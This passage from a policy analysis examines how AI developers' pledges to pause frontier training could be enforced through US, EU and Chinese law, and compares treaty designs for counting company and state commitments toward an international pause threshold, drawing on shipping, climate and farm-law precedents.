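If the company leaves the promise in place and trains secretly, it clearly breaks the law, but the penalties would be small compared with the gain. Even if a court counted every day of a year's secret training as a separate violation, they would total $365 million, less than 2 percent of the $20 billion gain assumed in the earlier escrow example. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $60 billion would be $1.8 billion, or 9 percent of the same gain.

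A drafter also needs to check which document contains the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He reads the framework as written for the law and the policy as the one meant "for real". If he is right, the attorney general might not be able to enforce a pause promise that appears only in the scaling policy.

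#### A European way to make a pledge binding

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers that sign the code of practice also commit to adopting a safety framework and following it. Most of the leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused. The European Commission could treat a breach of the framework as evidence that the company is failing to manage its risks, though the breach isn't an offence in itself.

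Article 93 of the EU AI Act is more useful to a drafter because it lets the European Commission make a developer's commitments binding. The developer may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk while discussing that risk with the Commission. A company that offered its pause pledge this way could no longer drop it just by changing its website. But the Commission would first have to accept that the pause reduced a risk within Europe, and it has more power over models sold there than over a training run in Texas.

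The Commission would also have to find out about a breach. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty's scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. A secret training run that harmed nobody would be even less likely to count as an incident, so a drafter shouldn't rely on this duty to expose such a run.

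#### Customers and investors

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. The agency usually starts with an order that binds the company for years. Facebook agreed to one in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. But the FTC can issue an order only when it alleges past wrongdoing, so a company can't request one just to bind itself. To act on a broken pause promise, the agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be easier if the company had advertised it.

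Securities law is a more serious threat to listed companies, which include Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and, since 19 November, Anthropic. It bars their executives from knowingly telling investors that the company has stopped training when it hasn't. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash, and its former chief executive paid $1 million himself. Personal liability may worry an executive more than a larger fine on the company.

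However, an honest change of mind is not fraud. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. That warning would help the company equally whether shareholders complained that it had paused or that it had abandoned a pause.

All these laws penalize lying more heavily than openly leaving the pause. This suits a pause, because rivals can resume at once if a company leaves openly, but one that cheats in secret may gain a permanent lead. The fines alone won't deter secret training, but attorneys general can demand documents, and SB 53 protects some employees who report violations, mainly those whose jobs involve managing the risk of serious incidents. If these measures halved the time to discovery from four quarters to two, the discount factor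 needed to keep a company from cheating in the earlier example would fall from 0.84 to 0.71, leaving aside the chance of a permanent lead.

The federal government could undo the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace those laws with a weaker federal one. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. Mowshowitz agrees on frontier safety, but would accept federal rules replacing state ones on matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

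### Extending the duty to every developer

Amodei's case for legislation in his November essay is that one company breaking ranks could endanger everybody, however safely the others behaved. He argued that only a mandate would secure universal compliance, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds his comparison with aviation and medicines, where companies can't opt out of the safety rules. His law would apply only to frontier developers and would rest on five principles:

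1. Risk assessment. A developer assesses each new frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, and reports serious incidents.
2. Testing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, or the training itself, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer admits them.
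4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose belongs here, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.
5. Pacing. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power but gives no figures.

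The second and fifth principles matter most to a drafter because they would let a government stop a training run. No American statute plainly allows the president to order every private developer to stop, so if he signed an international pause today, he might not be able to carry it out.

Amodei's proposed power would depend on the danger of a particular model, however. A law meant to support an international pause would need a further provision, along these lines:

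> When the agency finds that the activation condition of [the agreement] has been met, no covered developer may carry out restricted training until the agency finds that the pause has ended.

Under such a law, a developer that had refused every pledge would have to stop on the same day as one that had signed.

#### Whether Congress would pass it

Anthropic has not yet drafted the part of its proposal that comes closest to a pause. A federal bill that the company had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working on "if or how they can be converted into policy language". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a bad sign that the company offered Congress such a weak starting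 point.

The Democrats who will control the new Congress have promised to regulate AI. Stanton quotes two professors who disagree about whether Republicans will help. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto whatever passes and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a drafter would be unwise to plan on a federal pacing law before the next presidential election.

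Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would apply whatever other countries did, so it would not need an activation condition.

#### Objections to Amodei's plan

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost from a site hostile to Anthropic, quotes him complaining that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That answers part of the complaint, but an orderly process can still reach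 the wrong decision.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but worries about enforcement. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He also says the evaluators now inside the labs aren't getting the full employee-like access they were promised, because companies have intellectual property to protect. If even companies that volunteered are limiting access, a law requiring companies to admit evaluators would need to state exactly what the evaluators may see.

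The law would also apply only within the United States. Amodei's answer to Chinese competition is to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and protect American models from theft. These measures might slow Chinese developers and preserve an American lead, but they wouldn't make any Chinese developer stop. The chip restrictions may also make the Chinese government less willing to sign a pause with the United States.

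#### OpenAI's proposal without an enforcer

In the text that Altman and Brockman signed on the same day, OpenAI raises a similar problem, complaining that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that careful companies don't lose out. But it doesn't name an agency or law that would set them, and it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

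OpenAI was more specific in June, when its policy blueprint gave the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the job of evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute criticized the blueprint for listing obligations without explaining which had to come first. The November text is shorter and may simply leave out the institutional details. As written, though, any developer that disliked the standards could ignore them, and OpenAI would again be comparing itself with competitors whose work it couldn't see.

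### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the September calls for pacing was a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence"). President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The missing signatures matter because other developers rent computing power from both companies.

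Each signatory agreed to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all these measures. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

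There is no penalty for breaking the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". On legal force, the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Amodei welcomed the Accord but thinks voluntary commitments are not enough, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

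None of the four commitments requires a company to slow down or stop, so the Accord adds nothing to coverage. It is more useful as evidence of what the administration will tolerate. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which leaves each free to hold a model back. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and one of them could propose a pause at those meetings, but the president's signature does not protect them from antitrust law.

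Trump has refused to slow the industry down. In September he answered the pacing campaign with "whoever wins AI, wins", and he has argued that strict rules could help China catch up. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) wrote that the terms Trump offered the companies were, in sum, to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The administration has changed its position before. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently in reaction to the cybersecurity risks of new models. Amodei replied that the tests should be mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By the end of September, Trump was promoting self-policing instead. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary,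 says that a new group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Counted from the group's announcement on 4 October, that deadline falls around the start of February 2027.

### Making a company carry on

No general American law obliges a company to train a new model. If the government wanted a company to continue training, its most obvious tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other work. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, so a drafter should check that it is in force.

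Regulations under the act normally let a company decline an order for something it doesn't supply, so a developer could use that exception if told to train a model it has never built. The exception wouldn't cover an order to keep supplying a model it already sells, but obeying that order wouldn't break the model pledge, which allows a company to go on serving existing models during a pause. An order to improve an existing model for military use is a harder case, because the company could plausibly be said to supply that service already.

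The government came close to using the act against Anthropic in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict defence contractors' use of its products. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was indispensable and the second that it was dangerous.

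Anthropic refused, and the government punished the company rather than forcing it to comply. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon applied the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures before her while related litigation continued.

That dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, so it is imperfect evidence of what would happen in a pause. But it suggests that a company that defies the US government is more likely to lose contracts, perhaps to a competitor, than to be ordered to keep working. A company would have to weigh that loss when deciding whether to keep its pledge.

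The president also can't simply take over the data centres. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike, and the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress. Congress could grant that authority, but researchers could still resign, and the data centres would be of limited use for frontier training without them.

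### Chinese developers

China's leading developers are mostly private companies that compete hard, and some have already made safety promises. In May 2024 Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a state-backed industry alliance's commitments on matters such as testing and transparency.

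A Chinese company could therefore promise on its own not to start a training run, but it would have more trouble with inspection. China's data laws restrict what companies may send abroad and forbid them to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. An international inspector who wanted to read training records in Hangzhou would probably need Beijing's consent, even if the company was willing to share them.

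The company also could not credibly promise to resist an instruction from the state. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to start. A state that can do that to one of its most valuable companies could quickly make an AI developer pause or resume. The US government has some of the same powers, as Anthropic has experienced, but an American company can sue its government with a fair chance of winning.

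Open weights complicate a Chinese pledge further. Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, and Freedom Bunker counts new flagship releases nearly every month in 2026. If such a company stopped training, its pledge would not prevent anyone else with enough chips from continuing to train its last published model. The same is true of any American developer that publishes weights.

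In 2023 Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes the principle that AI should remain under human control. In 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. After the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, the White House announced an incident hotline with China and further cooperation, steps that Amodei applauded. China's statement called the talks the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither government committed to stopping any training. Drafters can use the dialogue to raise the question of a pause, which is useful because a Chinese company is unlikely to sign an international pause until it knows Beijing's view.

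### Three cases for the drafter

If the host government supports the pause, the drafter should first ask whether that government has the legal power to impose one. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A statute is harder to undo, and once one is in force, the company's pledge matters mainly for what the law leaves out, such as access for a foreign inspector or research that the statute doesn't define as training. The pledge is also useful before the law takes effect, because the company can stop while legislators are still debating.

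If the host government says nothing about the pledge, only general law supports it. The company should put the full text, including the notice period, in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, offer it to the European Commission as a binding commitment, and report on it to any investors. None of these steps applies to a developer that hasn't signed. The government's silence is also easy to mistake for consent. The administration made no public attempt to stop OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's delay in 2026, but those lasted days or weeks and didn't depend on a deal with competitors. A year-long joint pause that included Chinese companies would almost certainly force the administration to take a position.

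Trump's statements suggest that the position would be opposition. A company can still keep its pledge when its host is opposed, since it needs no licence to leave its chips idle. But the drafter should assume that the government will use its contracts and perhaps its emergency powers against the pause, and should get the company to say in advance what it will do. The model pledge needs an eighth clause:

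> 8. If a government orders [Company] to do anything this pledge forbids, [Company] will challenge the order in court and, unless the law prevents it, tell the inspector within [2] days. If [Company] complies with the order, the inspector will stop counting its capacity toward the percentage in clause 3.

The exception for legal secrecy is a weakness, because an order about military AI may well be classified. The inspector could partly make up for it by asking the company to confirm every month that it has received no such order. If a confirmation did not arrive, the other signatories would have reason to ask why, though a court might treat its absence as a disclosure.

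## Ways of writing company pledges into the activation condition

The model pledge specifies when a company must stop. An international pause also needs a rule for when governments must stop the developers under their jurisdiction, and that rule can give company signatures full weight, some weight or none. This section compares five designs for this rule. Clause 3 of the model pledge has to match the design a drafter picks, or companies and governments will be waiting for different events.

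An invented example shows how the designs differ. American developers hold 70 percent of the world's frontier computing power, split among four companies with 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. Chinese developers hold 25 percent and developers elsewhere hold 5 percent. The threshold is 75 percent. In January 2027, the American company with 15 percent refuses to sign the pledge, but the other three, which together hold 55 percent, sign it. In June 2027, China's government commits to stopping every Chinese developer once the pause takes effect. In March 2028, the United States passes a law that does the same for American developers. The dates below leave out notice periods.

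### Only states count

> This agreement takes effect [30] days after states with jurisdiction over at least [75] percent of the world's frontier computing power, including the United States and China, have ratified it. Each of these states will then prohibit restricted training by every developer under its jurisdiction. The secretariat will publish company pledges in a register but will not count them toward the threshold.

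In the example, the companies' signatures have no effect on the pause, which starts in March 2028 and covers 95 percent of capacity, including that of the company that refused to sign. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise works through states, obliging each party "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits. The treaty would also be hard to leave, because a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, which no company is likely to promise to do.

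Naming the two countries matters more for China than for the United States. Without American capacity the total can't pass 30 percent, so the United States has a veto whether or not the text names it. But the United States and the developers elsewhere add up to exactly 75 percent, so the pause could start without China if the text doesn't name it. Naming countries is risky, though. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

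Shipping treaties have long counted private property through states. The *International Convention for the Control and Management of Ships' Ballast Water* (2004), from the UN's International Maritime Organization, covers the water that ships carry for stability, which can spread harmful species. It was to take effect twelve months after at least 30 states, whose fleets together made up at least 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, had joined. Private companies own most of that tonnage, but each ship counts only through the state whose flag it flies, and that state must make the ship comply.

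Governments adopted the convention in February 2004, and it entered into force in September 2017. In October 2015, IMO reported that 44 states had joined, far more than the 30 required. The only unmet condition was the share of tonnage, because those states had only 32.89 percent.

The *Paris Agreement* (2015) needed 55 parties producing an estimated 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, and it took effect in less than eleven months. China and the United States, with about 38 percent of emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016. A share threshold can therefore be met quickly when the largest parties want it to be. But each country chose its own climate target and faced no penalty for missing it, so joining demanded little. A pause would demand a lot from its first day, which makes the ballast water rules the more worrying precedent, since they required shipowners to buy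 expensive equipment and took thirteen years to take effect.

Paris also offers a model for the register. Companies and cities could list their climate promises on a UN website, but these didn't count toward the 55 percent because their emissions were already part of some country's total. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, more than 1,200 American cities, states, companies and universities declared that they were "still in". This may have limited the damage, but it couldn't keep the United States in the agreement.

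The comparison with shipping fails for holdouts. Ships have to enter ports, where inspectors can check them, and the ballast water convention requires its parties to give ships from non-party countries "no more favourable treatment". A developer outside the pause can train a model without facing any foreign inspection. Governments do have more control over AI in one respect, because a shipowner can switch to another country's flag with some paperwork, while moving an existing data centre to another jurisdiction isn't possible that way.

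Critics can fairly say that this design wastes the companies' willingness to stop. In the example, three companies that are ready to pause keep training for fourteen months because the US government isn't ready. A supporter could answer that a joint pause against the government's wishes might not have lasted, and that the companies remain free to slow down separately, as two did in 2026. Legislators would also see from the register that most of the industry accepts a pause. This is a good defense only if the government is slow to act rather than unwilling.

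### Companies and states share one tally

> This pause takes effect when the states and developers that have committed to it together control at least [75] percent of the world's frontier computing power. The inspector will count each unit of computing power once, even if both a state and a developer have committed it.

Clause 3 of the model pledge already uses this counting method. In the example, the American companies' 55 percent and China's 25 percent add up to 80 percent, and the pause starts in June 2027, nine months earlier than if only states counted. The developers with the remaining 20 percent do not pause.

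The companies get a great deal of bargaining power. If the company with 10 percent of capacity leaves, coverage falls to 70 percent, below the threshold, so it can prevent the pause as China's government can, with less than half the capacity. Before signing, it could demand a weaker inspector or an exemption for the model it is about to finish.

Governments have used this kind of position before. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that came before the Paris Agreement, could take effect only when 55 countries had joined, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 percent, pulled out in 2001. Russia had 17 percent, and without it the other industrialised countries could not reach 55 percent. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade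 Organization, and President Putin said Russia would speed up its ratification of Kyoto. Russia ratified that November.

Beijing would have good reason to object to a single tally. It would be accepting a state's obligations in return for promises by American companies, while the American government promised nothing and could press those companies to resume. A drafter can partly meet this objection by letting China out automatically:

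> The pause ends if the percentage stays below [70] for [30] days.

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without such a clause doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force. China could then be bound by a pause that most American capacity had left, and would have to formally withdraw. With the floor at 70 percent instead of 75, the smallest signatory can't end the pause by leaving, though it can still prevent the pause from starting.

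The floor doesn't help if a company cheats secretly. This is the main weakness of a single tally, because more than two thirds of its coverage rests on company promises. Counting those promises at less than full weight would make the total more accurate but delay the start. The inspector should also accept only the standard text, because companies that write their own commitments tend to hedge them. xAI, for example, says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are serious enough, as Stelling and colleagues report from its safety framework.

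Another objection is that a single tally would be undemocratic, because three company boards could halt most American frontier training without a vote in Congress. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". But the boards would be stopping only their own companies' work, as any company may, and China's government would have agreed in advance to treat their signatures as sufficient.

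Treaties that let private promises count toward a threshold are hard to find. The International Labour Organization is a fairly close precedent. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and all four vote separately on new labour conventions. Employers help to write the conventions, but a convention binds a country only once its government ratifies it, and employers' votes don't count toward bringing it into force.

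### Two tallies, both required

> This pause takes effect when developers holding at least [50] percent of the world's frontier computing power have signed the pledge and states with jurisdiction over at least [75] percent have committed to enforce it.

The companies in the example meet their half of this condition in January 2027, and the states meet theirs in March 2028. The pause therefore starts on the same day as it would if only states counted, and covers the same 95 percent. The extra condition secures the companies' consent to things that a national law might leave out, such as access for a foreign inspector.

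Requiring companies' consent could block a pause even when both governments have committed to it. If the company with 25 percent had also refused, for example, the company tally would have been 30 percent, too low for the pause to start. The Chinese government could avoid this by ordering Chinese developers to sign, but a signature given under orders is little evidence of a company's consent.

A government that decides training is too dangerous shouldn't need permission from the companies doing it. American farm law is a possible model for including their approval without giving them a veto. Under the Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937, the Secretary of Agriculture can issue marketing orders, which regulate the quality of a crop and sometimes how much of it reaches the market. Normally, the packers and shippers of at least half the crop must first sign an agreement, and at least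 two thirds of the growers, counted by either number or volume, must approve. The order then binds every packer and shipper in the area, including those who opposed it.

If the packers and shippers refuse to sign, the Secretary can still issue the order, provided that the growers approve and that it is the only practical way to advance their interests. A pause agreement could include a similar override:

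> If the states have met their percentage and the developers have not met theirs within [90] days, the pause takes effect without them.

Companies would then have a reason to sign early, while they could still influence how inspections work, but they could only delay the pause.

Congress could also pass a law, modelled on marketing orders, that lets an agency order a slowdown once developers with two thirds of American frontier capacity approve. In the example, the three signatories hold 55 of the 70 American points, or 79 percent, so with their approval the agency could issue an order that also binds the company that refused. Such an order would bring company pledges much closer to a state commitment and carry less antitrust risk than a contract between competitors.

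But the law exists to protect farmers' incomes, and an industry with thousands of growers is very different from one with four large developers. A law that let the biggest AI companies vote to slow everyone down would look to many people like the regulatory capture that David Sacks warned of. The rule for ending an order would also be bad to copy. The Secretary must end an order when a majority of the growers, producing more than half the crop, want it ended. The same rule in a pause would let companies vote to end it as soon as they tired of it. And no international official has the Secretary's power to bind those who vote no.

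Those who vote no may also sue. In the 2002–03 season, the raisin order required 47 percent of the crop to go into a government-controlled reserve. The Horne family refused, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't take raisins without paying for them. An order to leave chips idle would be easier to defend, because the owner would keep the chips.

The Hong Kong Convention, a treaty on safe shipbreaking, illustrates when several tests are worth the delay. To take effect, it needed at least 15 states with at least 40 percent of world tonnage and enough shipbreaking capacity to handle 3 percent of their combined fleets, according to IMO's *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention*. Bangladesh, which has a large shipbreaking industry, and Liberia, which has one of the largest fleets, joined on the same day in June 2023. That brought the totals to 22 states, 45.81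 percent of world tonnage, and capacity for 3.31 percent of the combined fleets, the classification society Bureau Veritas (2023) reported. Governments had adopted the treaty in 2009, and it took effect in 2025.

The shipbreaking test was useful because it measured whether old ships would have somewhere suitable to go, which the tonnage test couldn't. A company tally would add less to a state tally, because the two mostly measure the same computers. A more informative second test would measure something different, such as the share of frontier data centres that inspectors can already enter. The Hong Kong treaty also isn't a precedent for company consent, since the shipbreaking yards counted only through their governments.

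### A company slowdown, then a state pause

> Stage one starts when developers holding at least [50] percent of the world's frontier computing power have signed the stage-one pledge. Each signatory will then use no more than [5] percent of its computing power to make models more capable. Stage two, the full pause, starts when states with jurisdiction over at least [75] percent of that power, including the United States and China, have committed to it. A developer's stage-one duties end when its host government's pause takes effect or [18] months after stage one starts, whichever is earlier.

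In the example, the three American companies slow down in January 2027 and the full pause follows in March 2028, four months before stage one would have expired. China's commitment in June 2027 counts toward stage two, but Chinese developers don't have to stop until the United States is also bound. Company pledges and state commitments stay in separate stages, so nobody mistakes a slowdown for a pause.

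Oil companies did something similar after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and polluted the English and French coasts. Seven of them launched TOVALOP, an agreement under which tanker owners promised to clean up their own spills or repay governments for doing so. According to ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by the organisation that ran the scheme, the agreement took full effect in October 1969, when its members had half of the world's tanker tonnage, and six months later they had 80 percent.

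Governments negotiated their own treaty on oil pollution in 1969, and the companies' agreement filled the gap until the treaty entered into force in 1975. *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977) reports that the agreement's members by then had 98 percent of the tanker fleet outside the communist countries, and that the treaty had replaced the agreement only in the 32 countries that had ratified it. The sample clause copies this gradual handover, since each company's pledge is replaced by its own government's pause on the day the pause takes effect. The handover fails if the government takes longer than 18 months, because the pledge then expires with no law to replace it.

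TOVALOP, the tanker owners' agreement, was somewhat softer than the treaty. A British minister told Parliament in 1975 that an owner could avoid paying under TOVALOP by proving it was not at fault, whereas the treaty imposed strict liability (Hansard, 1975). In 1978 the owners rewrote their agreement to match the treaty's main provisions. A stage-one pledge could also start with easier terms, as long as the drafter has the stage-two text ready to replace them.

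The main danger is that stage one relieves governments of the pressure to act. ITOPF describes TOVALOP as an interim measure, but countries were slow to ratify the treaties, and many continued to rely on the companies. The Swedish Club's *Rule 33 Membership of ITOPF* notes that the agreement lasted until February 1997, after which claimants had to turn to the treaties. TOVALOP's members still had 97 percent of tanker tonnage, and an insurer quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* warned that nobody was sure what would happen next. The 18-month limit in the sample clause is meant to stop a temporary slowdown from becoming an excuse for doing nothing more.

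TOVALOP gives less reason to expect that companies would sign. Tanker owners could insure themselves against the cost of a spill, and an owner who joined lost little if a rival stayed out. No insurer covers an AI developer against being overtaken. In the example, the American company with 15 percent could spend fourteen months gaining on three rivals held back by their own pledges.

The AI Futures Project offers a partial answer, though its proposals assume that the US government enforces the slowdown. It would prefer that the United States, China and other countries slow down together, but it sees value in an American slowdown even if the US or Chinese government resists a joint one. It thinks China might follow, because China also wants AI to be safe, and that experience with a domestic slowdown would help in designing an international system. These arguments don't address an American company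 that refuses to slow down. Stage one is therefore worth starting only if the companies that refuse are well behind, or if the signatories think the danger is serious enough to accept losing some ground to them. The signatories would also need antitrust clearance first.

### Pledges that lapse unless the government legislates

> The inspector will count a developer's pledge toward the [75] percent until [31 December 2027]. After that date, the inspector will count the developer's capacity only if its host government has enacted a law that requires the same conduct. The pause ends if the percentage stays below [70] for [30] days.

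This starts out like the single tally. In the example, the pause begins in June 2027 at 80 percent. On 1 January 2028 the American companies drop out of the count, which falls to 25 percent, and the pause stops at the end of the month. Everyone can then train for several weeks, until the American law passes in March, coverage rises to 95 percent and the pause starts again.

Those weeks could be dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international slowdown could drive very rapid progress if the agreement collapses. Finke argues that developers who expect an agreement to lapse on a fixed date can use the time before then to prepare, and that the date gives opponents of renewal something to organise around. A drafter could reduce the rush by requiring a gradual restart.

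The choice of date also affects whether the pause starts at all. If China had committed in November 2027, the American companies would have paused for only a few weeks, so China might have seen little reason to commit. Counting [12] months from the start of the pause would avoid this. But a pledge could then go unused for years, until the company's leaders had changed, so companies should also have to confirm it every January.

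The European Union accepts some voluntary promises from companies while keeping the option to legislate. Its ecodesign policy sets environmental standards for products such as printers and games consoles. Under a 2024 regulation, companies can propose their own standards as an alternative to binding rules, but only if the signatories account for at least 80 percent of the units on the market. In the earlier directive, from 2009, the threshold was "a large majority", which the Commission's 2016 guidelines set at 80 percent.

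The printer case supports the idea that a government can accept a company promise in place of a law, provided that it covers nearly everyone. But the 20 percent of printers left out don't cancel the electricity saved by the rest, while a developer with 20 percent of frontier capacity could undo a pause. Printer sales are also much easier to count than training compute.

The sample clause also sets its deadline for legislators, whereas the European Commission sets one for companies, which have to do well enough to avoid a law. In 2020 the Commission announced that it would regulate printers unless the industry agreed to an ambitious voluntary scheme within six months. It never got a scheme it considered good enough, and in 2022 it opted for regulation. Under the sample clause, the companies can do everything right and the pause can still end if legislators miss the deadline.

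So a government that opposes the pause can end it by doing nothing. In the United States, the president could also veto the bill and let the pause lapse. This is a serious weakness, but without a deadline the pause would rely indefinitely on promises that companies have been willing to rewrite. A deadline also makes the arrangement easier for China to accept, because Beijing knows how long it must rely on American companies' promises before either Washington is bound or the pause ends.

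Without a deadline, provisional arrangements can last for decades. Governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in 1948, and were still doing so when the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What happens in the example | Risk that it doesn't hold | Risk that it never starts | Speed | Companies' bargaining power |
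|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only states count | Pause from March 2028, covering 95% | Low | High: the US government can block it | Slow | Low: they can only lobby |
| One shared tally | Pause from June 2027, covering 80% | High: most of the coverage is company promises | Lowest, if China accepts company promises | Fast | High: a company with 10% can block it |
| Two tallies | Pause from March 2028, covering 95% | Lowest | Highest: governments or companies can block it | Slowest | High, or low with the 90-day override |
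| Company slowdown, then state pause | Slowdown from January 2027, covering 55%; pause from March 2028, covering 95% | High for the slowdown, low for the pause | Low for the slowdown, high for the pause | Fast, then slow | High over the slowdown, low over the pause |
| Pledges that lapse | Pause from June 2027 to January 2028, covering 80%; again from March 2028, covering 95% | High, especially at the deadline | Low | Fast | High until the deadline, then low |

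The right choice depends mostly on what the American government is likely to do. If it supports a pause and can pass a law, only states should count toward the threshold, because counting companies would mostly add delay. If it is sympathetic but slow, company pledges that expire on a set date would stop most frontier training months before a law would, and the expiry date might help get the law passed.

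In late 2026 the US administration opposed a pause. A rule that counted only states, or that required enough states and enough companies separately, would have had almost no chance of starting one soon. Counting states and companies together, or using pledges that lapse, could have formally started a pause, but only if China had agreed to be bound while the United States was not, which is hard to imagine. Starting with a company slowdown fits that situation best, because China need not stop until the United States is also bound. The drafter's hardest task would be finding enough American developers willing to slow down while at least one competitor did not.

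## Weighting companies without counting them twice

A single tally of companies and states has to count each unit of computing power only once, even if a company has pledged it and its government has also committed it. A company's promise should also count for less than a law, and one formula can meet both requirements.

### The rule

If a host government has committed, the inspector counts all the frontier capacity under its jurisdiction and ignores its companies' pledges. If it hasn't, the inspector multiplies the weight of each company that has pledged by a credibility discount and adds up the results:

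C = Σₕ [ Sₕ × Wₕ + (1 − Sₕ) × Σᵢ (qᵢ × wᵢ) ]

- C is coverage, as a percentage of the world's frontier capacity.
- h stands for a host government. The first Σ means adding up the bracket for all of them.
- Sₕ is 1 if government h has committed and 0 if it hasn't.
- Wₕ is all the frontier capacity under government h, including companies that refused to pledge.
- i stands for a company under government h that has pledged. The second Σ adds up those companies.
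- wᵢ is the company's own capacity.
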